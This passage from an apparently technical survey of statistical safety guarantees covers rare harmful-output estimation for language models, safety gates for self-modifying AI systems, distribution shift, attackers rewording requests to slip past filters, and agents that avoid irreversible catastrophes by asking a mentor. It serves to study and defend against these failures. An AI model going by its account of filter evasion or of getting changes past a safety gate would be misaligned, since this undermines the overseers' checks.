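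Which method is best depends on how heavily one penalises overestimates and underestimates. Parulekar and Liu found that the older activation method tends to overestimate rare probabilities. It did better than their own method when they penalised underestimates heavily, and mostly worse when they penalised both errors about equally. They also point out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust their estimates before scoring them, which is impossible in practice because those probabilities are unknown.

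It may also be possible to calculate a failure rate from a network's weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple, very wide networks by working out how each layer transforms the distribution of its inputs, and needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. But these networks have random weights, and for trained networks the paper only conjectures that such calculations can match any other estimation method, given a record of how training produced the weights.

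These experiments mostly concern single tokens or numbers, whereas a company wants to know how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate this for one query at a time. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so a query it refuses once may get a harmful answer on another attempt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests, without special wording to get around its safety training. When the model always chose the most likely word, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it chose words at random and had 10,000 attempts at each request, it answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once.

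Angell and colleagues avoid making 10,000 attempts by altering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change by importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about 10^-4 from 500 answers. The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm, and a capable enough model might produce harm that the judge overlooks. Plain sampling also cannot check the smallest estimates. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^-12, but it rose to 0.0015 when another model rephrased the request without trying to make it more effective. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when another user words the same request differently.

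Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries instead. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour and track how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10^-6 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it does so again with every further factor of ten, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce the behaviour with probability 0.002, and the worst of a million with probability 0.065. More precisely, they fit a straight line to the ten highest values of −log(−log p), plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of queries with values at least that high.

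Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, gives conditions under which such a line is a good approximation. Jones and colleagues assume that their queries meet these conditions, that the test reaches far enough into the tail, and that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for the worst-query forecast, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. They tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set contained, so a forecast for billions of queries would assume that the line continues further than anyone has checked. A company could use such forecasts to decide where to look for failures, but they lack the kind of guarantee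 that a clean test gives.

### Testing a training method

A company that retrains its filter every week might prefer to test the training method once and then trust every filter it produces. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that this is much harder than testing one filter. The test now concerns the method's expected risk when it trains on n examples, and the tester has N examples in all. The tester may run the method as often as it likes, on any data it can construct, but does not analyse how the method works.

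To see the difficulty, suppose that the filter reads full text and that the method normally produces a perfect one. But if its training data contain any of certain rare texts, it produces a filter that is always wrong. Let these texts be just common enough to appear in a fraction τ of training sets of size n. The method's expected risk is then τ. The tester's N examples contain none of them with probability (1 − τ)^(N/n), and with infinitely many possible texts, the tester cannot expect to guess which ones to try. It then has the same evidence as for a perfect method. A test that wrongly approves a method with probability at most α can therefore approve a perfect one with probability at most

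α / (1 − τ)^(N/n).

This agrees, apart from a small correction, with the limit that Luo and Barber prove for a perfect method. They also show that a very simple test nearly reaches that limit. The tester splits the data into batches of n + 1, trains a filter on n examples from each batch and tests it on the one left over, so each training run provides a single test result. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method's expected risk with 10,000 training examples is below 10 per cent, the company needs 29 batches without an error, or about 290,000 examples. To show the same for one filter that it has already trained, it needs 29 test examples without an error.

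Repeated cross-validation on overlapping parts of the data cannot get around this limit. It also generally doesn't help to assume that the method is stable, meaning that removing one training example seldom changes the filter's performance much. The limit disappears only if the method is so stable that nearly every training set produces a filter with the same risk, in which case testing one of those filters is enough.

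### Checking that no better filter exists

A test can show that a filter errs on 10 per cent of requests, but not whether another filter in H would err on only 5 per cent. Suppose a contractor with plenty of data trains the filter and claims that it is close to the best in H. The company can measure the filter's own risk with little data, but checking that no other filter in H is much better seems to require learning the best one.

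*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) shows that checking a model sometimes takes less data than learning one, because the contractor can supply evidence that the company can check without trusting the contractor. For example, a filter might have a separate cut-off on the suspicion score for each of d customers. The contractor can report how harmful and harmless requests are mixed at different scores, in a form that implies no set of cut-offs does much better. The company then only has to check whether its own sample fits the report. Checking a sample against a stated distribution over k outcomes takes on the order of √k examples, while learning an unknown distribution takes on the order of k. For 10,000 customers, the dependence on d therefore falls from about 10,000 to about 100, leaving aside constants and factors that depend on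 ε. The paper also constructs a class for which checking needs nearly as many examples as learning, so the reduction does not hold in general.

### Systems that keep modifying themselves

If an AI system keeps changing its own weights, every change creates a new model to test. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δ_n and a safe one with probability t_n. Scrivens requires the δ_n to have a finite sum, which limits the risk over an unlimited future, and the t_n to have an infinite sum, so that the system never stops improving.

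Scrivens argues that no gate that classifies changes by their features can do both. If safe and unsafe changes overlap, then under suitable conditions t_n is at most C × δ_n^β for some constants C and β < 1. A gate that is stricter about unsafe changes therefore also rejects more safe ones. Suppose the gate uses one numerical feature, which is normally distributed in each group, with means one standard deviation apart. If the gate accepts one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones.

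The impossibility result applies only if δ_n falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that the argument fails for some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), and that a classifier might then meet both conditions. The practical limit also depends heavily on how well the features separate the two groups. If the means are five standard deviations apart instead of one, then by the same calculation the gate could accept about 600,000 safe changes in a million. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three physical control systems, but another system or better features could give a different figure.

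To escape the impossibility result, Scrivens proposes a "verifier" that accepts any change that keeps the weights within a certain distance of a model already known to be safe. If there is a known limit on how fast behaviour can change as the weights change, every model within that distance is safe too. But this verifier is also a rule that accepts some changes and rejects others. It accepts no unsafe changes only because there are none near the checked model, which contradicts the overlap assumed in the impossibility proof. The verifier succeeds because it uses the limit on how fast behaviour can change, which the classifier does not have.

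That knowledge is hard to obtain for large models. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens estimated the rate of change by trying random changes and multiplied the result by five for safety. A model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 models tested within the permitted distance were safe. By the zero-failure rule, 50 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent, so the claim of zero risk depends on the estimated rate of change. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, with about 7 billion weights, the permitted distance allows only about two training steps.

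The guarantee also covers only the scenarios in which the original model was checked. Every safe change the gate accepts counts equally, so it can accept changes forever while the system stays close to where it started. Moving further requires checking a new model and measuring distance from that one.

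## Guarantees when deployment differs from the data

The guarantees so far assume that the company's examples come from the same distribution as the requests the filter receives in use. Suppose one of the 20 yes/no features records whether an automated program sent the request, and the company collected all its data before it let programs use the chatbot. That feature was "no" in every example, so half of the 1,048,576 possible feature strings could not appear in the data. If the company then opens the chatbot to programs and closes it to everybody else, every new request will have a feature string from that missing half.

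This is an extreme case of distribution shift, and it makes the no-free-lunch bound worse. For any filter the company trains, one labelling of the new half matches all the filter's answers there and another contradicts them all, and both labellings fit the old data perfectly. In the original theorem, a large enough sample covers a finite domain, but here no number of old examples helps. Three billion tests on old requests without an error would rule out a failure rate of one in a billion on the old traffic, but the filter could still be wrong about every new request. If only a share q of the new requests are strings that could not appear in the data, some labelling still gives an expected risk of at least q/2.

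The problem is much milder if the old traffic contained every kind of request at a reasonable rate. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, measures this coverage by the weight ratio C, the smallest ratio of an input's old probability to its new one. If each input keeps its label, the new risk is at most the old risk divided by C. If no string has become more than twice as common, C is at least 1/2, so an old risk of 0.005 guarantees a new risk of at most 0.01. Under the zero-failure rule, establishing that old risk takes 598 clean tests, instead of the 299 needed for 0.01. If some strings might become 1,000 times as common, it takes about 300,000. The company also has to justify its value of C, which is hard when attackers decide what to send. If noise keeps the old risk at 0.1 or more, a weight ratio of 1/2 cannot guarantee a new risk below 0.2.

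### Three assumptions about the shift

Most theory on this subject, known as domain adaptation, uses one or more of three weaker assumptions. The first is covariate shift, which means that the frequency of inputs may change but each input keeps the same probability of being harmful. The second is that any two filters in the hypothesis class H disagree about as often on new requests as on old ones. Let A be the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of filters in H. The third is that a single filter in H has low risk on both old and new requests. Let λ be the lowest sum of old and new risk that any filter in H achieves.

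If A and λ are both small, a filter that does well on the old traffic also does well on the new:

new risk of h ≤ old risk of h + A + λ.

To see why, let h* be the filter that achieves λ. On new requests, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most A more often on new requests than on old ones. On old requests, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

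The company can estimate A from unlabelled requests, but not λ, because λ depends on the labels of new requests. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually takes at least some labelled examples from the new distribution.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that looking at unlabelled new requests before choosing a filter does not let a learner manage without one of these assumptions. Covariate shift with a small A is not enough for any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the domain, and covariate shift with a small λ is not enough for threshold filters, half-spaces and similar classes. In both cases there are old and new input distributions such that, for every learner and any number of labelled old and unlabelled new requests, some labelling gives a risk in use of at least 1/2 with probability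 at least 1/2.

The proof for a small A uses two labellings that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose the filter applies a cut-off to a suspicion score with three decimal places. All old requests are harmless and have scores that end in an odd digit, while all new requests have scores that end in an even digit. Both sets of scores are spread evenly over the range. Two cut-offs disagree only on the scores between them, and the old and new probabilities of any such interval differ by at most about 0.002. The new requests might all be harmless or all be harmful. Covariate shift holds either way, because no score occurs in both old and new traffic. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so its risks in the two cases add up to 1.

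Real scores do not alternate like this, but the example shows a general weakness of the covariate shift assumption. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when the domain is much larger than both samples, hardly any input appears in both. Almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with the assumption.

They also examine reweighting, a common method that gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. Suppose the old scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all requests are harmful except those that score between 0.05 and 0.15. Those below 0.05 are well-disguised attacks. The best cut-off for this traffic is 0.15, which wrongly lets through only the disguised attacks, or 5 per cent of requests. Now suppose that all new requests score below 0.05. If they are disguised attacks too, the old cut-off lets them all through, while reweighting moves the cut-off to 0 and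 correctly blocks them. But if they come from innocent new users, the old cut-off makes no errors and reweighting blocks every request by mistake. The labelled old requests and the unlabelled new ones are the same in both cases, so the company can't use them to decide whether to reweight.

### Sample sizes that grow with the domain

The new requests in the innocent-user example violate covariate shift, and the alternating digits give a weight ratio of zero. Ben-David and Urner (2012) exclude both cases in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* by assuming that one function labels both kinds of traffic and that the weight ratio is at least 1/2. Their class H contains only two filters, one that marks everything harmful and one that marks everything harmless, so its VC dimension is 1 and A is zero. One of these filters is perfect on the new traffic,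 and a single labelled new request would show which.

The learner instead gets s labelled old requests and t unlabelled new ones. For ε + δ < 1/2, no learner can guarantee a risk in use of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|),

where |X| is the size of the domain. For 20 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 960. For 40 features it is about 984,000, although the class still contains just two filters.

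The square root comes from the same calculation as the birthday problem. Suppose the old requests are spread evenly over the whole domain, and a random half of the strings are harmful. The new requests are spread evenly over either the harmful half or the harmless half. The learner has practically no evidence about which half it is unless a new request matches a labelled old one. With 480 old requests, 480 new ones and 20 features, the expected number of matches is only 480²/1,048,576, or about 0.22.

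Most of the data can be unlabelled, which makes the requirement easier to meet. In this example, a million new requests would cover about 85 per cent of the half they come from. Each labelled old request would then match one of them with probability about 0.43, so ten labels would give at least one match more than 99 per cent of the time. Ben-David and Urner prove that, in more general settings, the number of labels needed can return to its usual dependence on the VC dimension, while the unlabelled sample remains large.

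The required sample size still grows exponentially with the number of scores when the labels are smooth. The survey reports that with n scores between 0 and 1 and λ-Lipschitz labels, where λ now stands for the smoothness constant and is above 1, |X| in the formula becomes (λ + 1)^n. For 20 scores and a constant of 3, the formula again gives about 984,000 examples. Ben-David shows that the nearest-neighbour rule works under covariate shift with smooth labels and a positive weight ratio C, but the distance term in its error bound grows by a factor of 1/C. With 20 scores, offsetting a weight ratio of 1/2 requires 2^21, or about two million, times as many examples under this bound.

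If the company knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains a perfect filter for the old traffic, and C is at least 1/2, it can learn a filter with risk ε/2 on that traffic and needs no new requests. The lower bound applies because the company's class contains a perfect filter only for the new traffic, while the old labels form a random pattern that neither filter fits.

New requests can be necessary even when the company knows every label. Suppose the filter must use a single cut-off and can flag requests either above or below it. Requests score 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 equally often, and only those at 0.5 are harmless, so no cut-off gets all three right. If the new traffic scores only 0.1 and 0.5, the filter should flag low scores, and if it scores only 0.5 and 0.9, the filter should flag high ones. The survey describes a result of this kind for half-spaces, where no number of labelled old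 requests can replace seeing some of the new ones.

The same information helps a company that already has filters for several products. Suppose each filter is perfect on its own product's requests and wrong on the other products' requests. If a new product receives a mixture of traffic from two of them, choosing between their filters by a fair coin gives a risk of 1/2. According to the survey, Mansour and colleagues solved this by weighting each filter by how likely its own product is to have produced the request. If every filter has a risk of at most ε on its own traffic, the weighted combination has a risk of at most ε on any such mixture.

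### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for each request

Risk is an average, so even without a shift, a filter with a risk of 0.01 could be wrong about every request from a customer who sends 1 per cent of the traffic. If that customer's share grows to a third, the risk also rises to a third. The company would be safer with a guarantee for each request.

Suppose the company wants to predict Y, the cost in dollars of answering a request badly, with an interval that contains the true cost 95 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction does this on average for any prediction model and any distribution. In its simplest version, the company trains the model on part of its data and measures the size of the prediction errors on, say, 99 other requests. The interval for a new request is the predicted cost plus or minus the 95th smallest of those errors. The new error is equally likely to have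 any rank among the 100, so it falls within this limit with probability at least 0.95.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose intervals are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but never for patients under 25. They wanted to know how much the guarantee can be strengthened without assumptions about the distribution. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, had already shown that guaranteeing 95 per cent coverage at every individual input, without such assumptions, makes the intervals useless. If each exact input has probability zero, as with continuous measurements, the intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input.

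Barber and colleagues therefore ask only for coverage of 1 − α within every group of inputs whose share of the population is at least g. A crude method achieves this by raising the overall coverage to 1 − αg. Even if all the misses fall in one group of share g, they make up at most a fraction α of that group. For α = 0.05 and groups of at least 10 per cent, the company would need 99.5 per cent coverage overall.

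They prove that no method can do substantially better. Let L(p) be the shortest average length of intervals that cover with probability p, chosen by somebody who knows the distribution. If no single input has positive probability, any method with the group guarantee has an expected length of at least the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαg).

At c = 1, this is the length for the crude method. When prediction errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere, c = 1 also gives the minimum length in this example. The interval then has to extend 2.81 standard deviations to each side instead of 1.96, or 4.06 for groups as small as one in a thousand.

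The proof relies on the fact that a method cannot distinguish a continuous distribution from a very long list. A random sample of n entries from a list of M examples, with M far larger than n, will almost never contain the same entry twice, so it looks like a sample from the original distribution. But every input on the list occurs only once, so a group of inputs can pick out exactly the entries with unusually high or low costs. The method must cover 95 per cent of that group too, so its intervals must be wide enough to contain most of these outliers. Because the method cannot tell the list from the original distribution, its intervals must be that wide under the original distribution as well.

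This argument does not apply to the 20-feature filter, because its inputs can repeat. The company could run conformal prediction separately for each feature string. But an interval with 95 per cent coverage needs at least 19 held-out examples, so covering all 1,048,576 strings would take about 20 million examples, even if they were spread evenly across the strings. Exact repeats are rare among full-text requests, so the difficulty there is close to the one in the theorem.

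Coverage is much easier to guarantee for groups chosen in advance. The company can divide its customers into ten groups and calibrate an interval for each, so that every group gets the promised coverage. If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the widest interval required by any group that contains the request. They prove that these intervals are close to the best possible for the same model and groups if the VC dimension of the collection of groups is well below gn/log² n, where n is now the number of held-out examples. For example, each group could contain all requests within some distance of some point. The collection of all such groups has a VC dimension of 21 when each request has 20 scores. If the groups can separate almost any 2n + 2 inputs in every possible way, the crude method is again essentially the best available, at least when the guarantee must cover all exchangeable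 data, meaning data whose order carries no information.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results even for estimating only the mean or median outcome at each input. A company that wants reliable predictions for individuals must therefore assume something about how similar requests behave, or decide in advance which groups matter.

### Inputs that an attacker can alter

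An attacker can deliberately create a shift by slightly changing a harmful request until the filter lets it through. A filter's robust risk is the probability that an attacker can cause an error by making some permitted change to a fresh request. A filter can have a low ordinary risk but a high robust risk, because the altered requests may be very rare in normal traffic.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the two in a simple model. Each request has N numerical scores. Harmful requests are centred on θ and harmless ones on −θ, where θ has length √N, so a typical score has an average of about 1 or −1. Each score also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of order N^(1/4). With high probability, a single labelled example is enough to learn a filter with an ordinary risk of at most 1 per cent.

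If an attacker can change every score by up to r, where r is between N^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, on the order of r²√N examples are enough for a robust risk of 1 per cent. With fewer than about r²√N / log N examples, no learner can do much better than chance. For a fixed r, the robust filter needs about ten times as much data when the number of scores rises from 10,000 to a million, while the ordinary filter still needs one example.

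The reason is that an attacker can exploit small errors in many weights even when those errors cancel out on ordinary requests. The simplest filter uses the scores of one labelled example as its weights. On a fresh request, the weighted sum typically has the correct sign and a size of about N. But the noise makes each weight about N^(1/4) in size, so an attacker who moves every score by r against the sign of its weight can change the sum by about rN^(5/4), which is more than N unless r is tiny. Averaging m examples divides the noise in the weights by √m. The attacker can then change the sum by only about rN^(5/4)/√m, which is less than N once m exceeds r²√N.

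The number of extra examples a filter needs to be robust depends on the data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every score is either 1 or −1. Linear filters again need many more examples to be robust, but a filter that first rounds each score to 1 or −1 removes small changes completely and needs only one example. Yes/no features would also protect a filter against small numerical changes, but not against an attacker who can change an answer from yes to no.

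The experimental results are consistent with both models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white, training against attacks gave about 90 per cent accuracy under attack. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the trained network classified almost all its training images correctly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was 87 per cent without an attack but only 47 per cent with one. More data might narrow this gap, though the theory does not prove that a lack of data caused it.

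Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every class of finite VC dimension remains learnable when an attacker can change the inputs at deployment, whatever the data distribution and whatever changes the attacker may make. But their method sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension, and the learner may have to return a predictor from outside the class. For some classes of VC dimension 1, a learner that always returns a member of the class cannot meet a robust guarantee with any amount of data.

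Their construction starts with 3m harmful requests, each of which an attacker can reword in many ways. Every filter in the class misses one rewording of each of m requests, and no two filters miss the same rewording. The traffic contains only 2m of the requests, and some filter in the class catches all their rewordings. A learner restricted to the class can use m examples to check filters on the requests it has seen, but it can't tell which of the others will occur. Montasser and colleagues show that its robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, as in the original no-free-lunch theorem. A learner that may choose a filter outside the class can succeed here by flagging every rewording of every request.

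### Testing for a shift and declining to answer

The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation concern learners that must always produce a filter and use it. A learner could instead compare the old and new inputs and give no guarantee if they differ too much. Adam Klivans and colleagues have published learners of this kind since 2024. Such a learner may reject a shifted distribution, but it must accept when the inputs' distribution has not changed.

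The earlier bound with A and λ gives an idea of how much data such a test needs. Suppose the company has 1,000 candidate filters, which form 499,500 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 168,000 unlabelled requests from each distribution are enough to estimate all the differences in disagreement to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence. If the largest difference and λ are both small, a filter with low old risk also has low new risk. The test cannot check whether λ is small, and it would accept the alternating digits. It may also reject a harmless shift, such as one towards requests that the filter classifies perfectly. Larger classes also require more computation. The 3.5 billion "and" rules form about 6 × 10^18 pairs, so a practical test has to exploit the structure of the class instead of checking each pair.

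Rejecting all the new traffic is wasteful if only part of it is unfamiliar. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the learner abstain on individual requests. The learner receives labelled examples from the old distribution and a batch of unlabelled new requests. An attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the filter may have chosen the new requests. If a class of bounded VC dimension contains a filter that classifies both old and new requests correctly, the learner makes few errors on the batch and rarely abstains on old traffic.

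A simplified version for the 1,000 candidates shows how this is possible. The learner picks a filter h that makes no errors on the old sample. It then looks for another error-free candidate that disagrees with h on more than 1 per cent of the batch, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this with the remaining requests until it finds no such candidate. Each round removes more than 1 per cent of the batch, so there are fewer than 100 rounds. The learner uses h to answer the requests that remain. The correct filter is also error-free on the old sample, so the remaining requests on which it disagrees with h make up at most 1 per cent of the batch. The learner therefore gets at most 1 per cent of the batch wrong, wherever the batch came from.

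To also keep abstentions on old traffic to about 1 per cent, every error-free candidate must have a risk of at most 0.0001 on that traffic, because the disagreements from up to 100 rounds add up. By the formula for finite classes, this takes about 99,000 labelled examples at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 991 for the ordinary guarantee. For larger classes, Goldwasser and colleagues have an algorithm that is efficient if the company can run ERM efficiently.

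The learner needs the whole batch to avoid abstaining too often. Suppose each filter flags a single band of scores and the old sample contains no harmful requests. A narrow harmful band could lie around any score missing from the sample. A learner that abstained whenever two filters with no errors on the sample disagreed would abstain on every new score, even in ordinary traffic. With the batch, it can ignore any band that contains too few of the requests it has to label.

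The guarantee does not limit how often the learner abstains on new traffic. If the company assumes nothing about the requests that programs send, every labelling of them fits the old data, so the learner may have to abstain on nearly all of them. Abstaining avoids the errors, but somebody else has to decide what to do with those requests.

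## Learning safe behaviour and human preferences from limited data

So far, the worst result of a mistake in the company's case was one wrong label. Suppose the company turns its chatbot into an agent that runs commands on customers' computers, where one wrong command can destroy data that nobody has backed up. An error rate of 1 per cent could then mean an irreparable loss about once per hundred commands, and the agent can't learn which commands are dangerous by trying them.

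### Traps and mentors

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two environments to show why trial and error fails here. In the first, command a earns one point at every step, while command b leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state in which the agent never earns anything again. In the second, the commands are swapped. Before its first command the agent has the same information in both environments, so in at least one of them it enters the trap with probability at least 1/2. In that environment it loses, on average, at least half of the points it could have earned, however many steps follow. The argument resembles the pairing argument for unseen inputs, except that here the observation that would distinguish the two environments may itself put the agent in the trap.

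Most theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, assumes that the agent can recover from every error or that somebody occasionally resets the environment. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed under those assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

A human supervisor can supply the missing information. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent receives an input at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what he or she would do. Let μ_t(x, y) be the probability that action y on input x avoids a catastrophe at step t. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product

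μ_1(x_1, y_1) × μ_2(x_2, y_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T),

and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as T grows, while the fraction of steps on which the agent asks also approaches zero.

They assume that knowledge transfers between similar inputs, a condition they call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, then for any two inputs

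|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Copying the mentor's answer for a very similar input is therefore almost as safe as asking again.

### Why the agent may have to keep asking

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, if the agent's rate of asking the mentor for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

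As an example of the construction, suppose that each input is a single score drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and that L = 1. The agent takes a million steps and asks at most 100 times. The opponent divides the range into 10,000 equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section, but in the middle it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the most that local generalization allows. The chance averages 1 in 40,000 over the whole section.

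An answer about one section gives no information about any other, so in at least 9,900 sections the agent can only guess. It takes the wrong action about 495,000 times. Each wrong action is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the probabilities add up to about 12.4, so the chance that none of them does is about e^(−12.4), or four in a million.

The opponent must use neither too many sections nor too few. With one section per step, wrong actions would be so close to harmless that the agent would escape with probability about 0.88. With only 100 sections, the agent could ask about every one. If the agent asks on a vanishing fraction of steps, a suitable number in between always exists for large T. As in the original no-free-lunch theorem, the bad environment depends on the agent and on T, and averaging over random labellings proves that it exists.

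### When the rate of asking can fall to zero

In that construction, the class of possible mentors shatters a set with one input from each section, so its VC dimension grows with T. The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each input, comes from a known class that is easier to learn. Plaut and colleagues require the class to have either a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the depth of its deepest complete Littlestone tree, or a finite VC dimension, in which case they also require that the opponent cannot concentrate the inputs too heavily in a small region.

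*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer version of the method. Suppose again that the input is one score and L = 1. There are two possible actions, the mentor follows one of 1,000 candidate policies, and the agent will take a trillion steps. On a random one in 1,000 steps, the agent asks the mentor and discards every candidate that disagrees with the answer. On the other steps, it follows a majority vote of the remaining candidates. Each time the vote is wrong on a step where the agent asks, the agent discards at least half of the remaining candidates, so this can happen at most nine times. Because the agent picks those steps at random, it can expect at most about 9,000 wrong votes over all the steps.

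Nine thousand wrong commands would be too many if each could be fatal, so the agent follows a second rule. Before it acts, it looks for an earlier input, within a distance of one millionth of the current one, on which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. By local generalization, each wrong action then adds at most a one in a million chance of catastrophe, so nine thousand of them add at most 0.009. The second rule adds on the order of two million questions, few compared with the billion that the agent asks at random.

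This works so well because a few million answers can cover a single score at intervals of a millionth. With 20 scores, covering the cube as finely would take on the order of 10^120 answers. In general, with n scores, both the excess chance of catastrophe and the rate of asking fall in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2)),

ignoring logarithms. For 20 scores, reducing either of them tenfold takes 10^42 times as many steps. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without ever risking much, but it doesn't promise that this will happen within any realistic period unless a few numbers describe the inputs.

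The guarantee also depends on local generalization, the assumption that what the agent learns about one input carries over to similar inputs. Commands that look similar can have very different effects. Two may differ by a single space, yet one deletes a temporary folder and the other deletes the whole disk. Plaut and colleagues respond with the example of a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not really similar, and a good encoding of the images would place them far apart. The agent does not need to know the encoding, only how far each new input is from earlier ones. They concede that even detecting unfamiliar inputs is far from trivial. Without an assumption of this kind, the guarantee fails even for a class of finite VC dimension, because every departure from the mentor's policy might be fatal.

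An agent that only avoids catastrophes may still be useless. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with irreversible changes, where reward and later states depend on earlier actions. Because the agent never observes μ, it behaves the same whichever μ is correct, so the safety guarantee covers every μ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose μ to represent the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and show that the agent must then reach nearly the same states as the mentor and earn nearly the same reward.

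Kosoy earlier proved a similar guarantee under different assumptions. Her agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses about how the environment works and how its advisor behaves. One of the hypotheses is true, and the number of possible states is also finite. The agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best policy for it, but it hands over to the advisor unless every remaining hypothesis implies that the next action is safe. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent can then do better than its advisor in the long run, whereas the agents of Plaut and colleagues aim only to match theirs.

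Over a horizon of H steps, Kosoy's bounds grow as H^(3/4) for total regret and H^(1/4) for the number of times the agent hands over. For 100 million steps, these are 1 million and 100, before constants. But the constants grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, that factor is more than 30,000, so the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 10^18 steps.

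Sometimes no mentor is available, and the agent's only alternative to acting is to abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that earns nothing when it abstains, at most 1 when it acts, and possibly a very large loss. When it abstains, it doesn't find out what acting would have earned. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 inputs, all at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar, and the reward can change by up to 1 per unit of distance. Acting may earn 1 every time, or it may lose 999 the first time. An agent that never acts misses out on 1,000 points in the good case, and one that acts even once loses 999 in the bad case. Any strategy therefore has an expected regret of about 500 or more in one of the two cases. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution and acting is beneficial on the most familiar input, a cautious agent can learn from inputs near it,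 and its average regret per step falls to zero. The experience it needs again grows exponentially with the number of scores.

### What people do and what they want

A mentor's example is only as good as the mentor, and some tasks are new to everybody, so it would be better to learn what people want. An ideal learner would extrapolate correctly from some data about human values to every new situation, and ask for more data whenever it was unsure. Without assumptions about human values, no learner can guarantee this, because the judgements it has seen are compatible with any judgements about other situations.

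This argument shows that a guarantee for learning human values needs explicit assumptions about those values, for example that people's approval depends on a few features or follows a fairly short rule. It does not show that learning them is impossible, or even difficult in practice, since the same argument applies to image classification, which machines do well.

Values may be harder to learn than pictures for a separate reason. People usually label photographs correctly, but their behaviour reflects their mistakes as well as their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to tell mistakes from wishes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees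 only the resulting policy, p(R).

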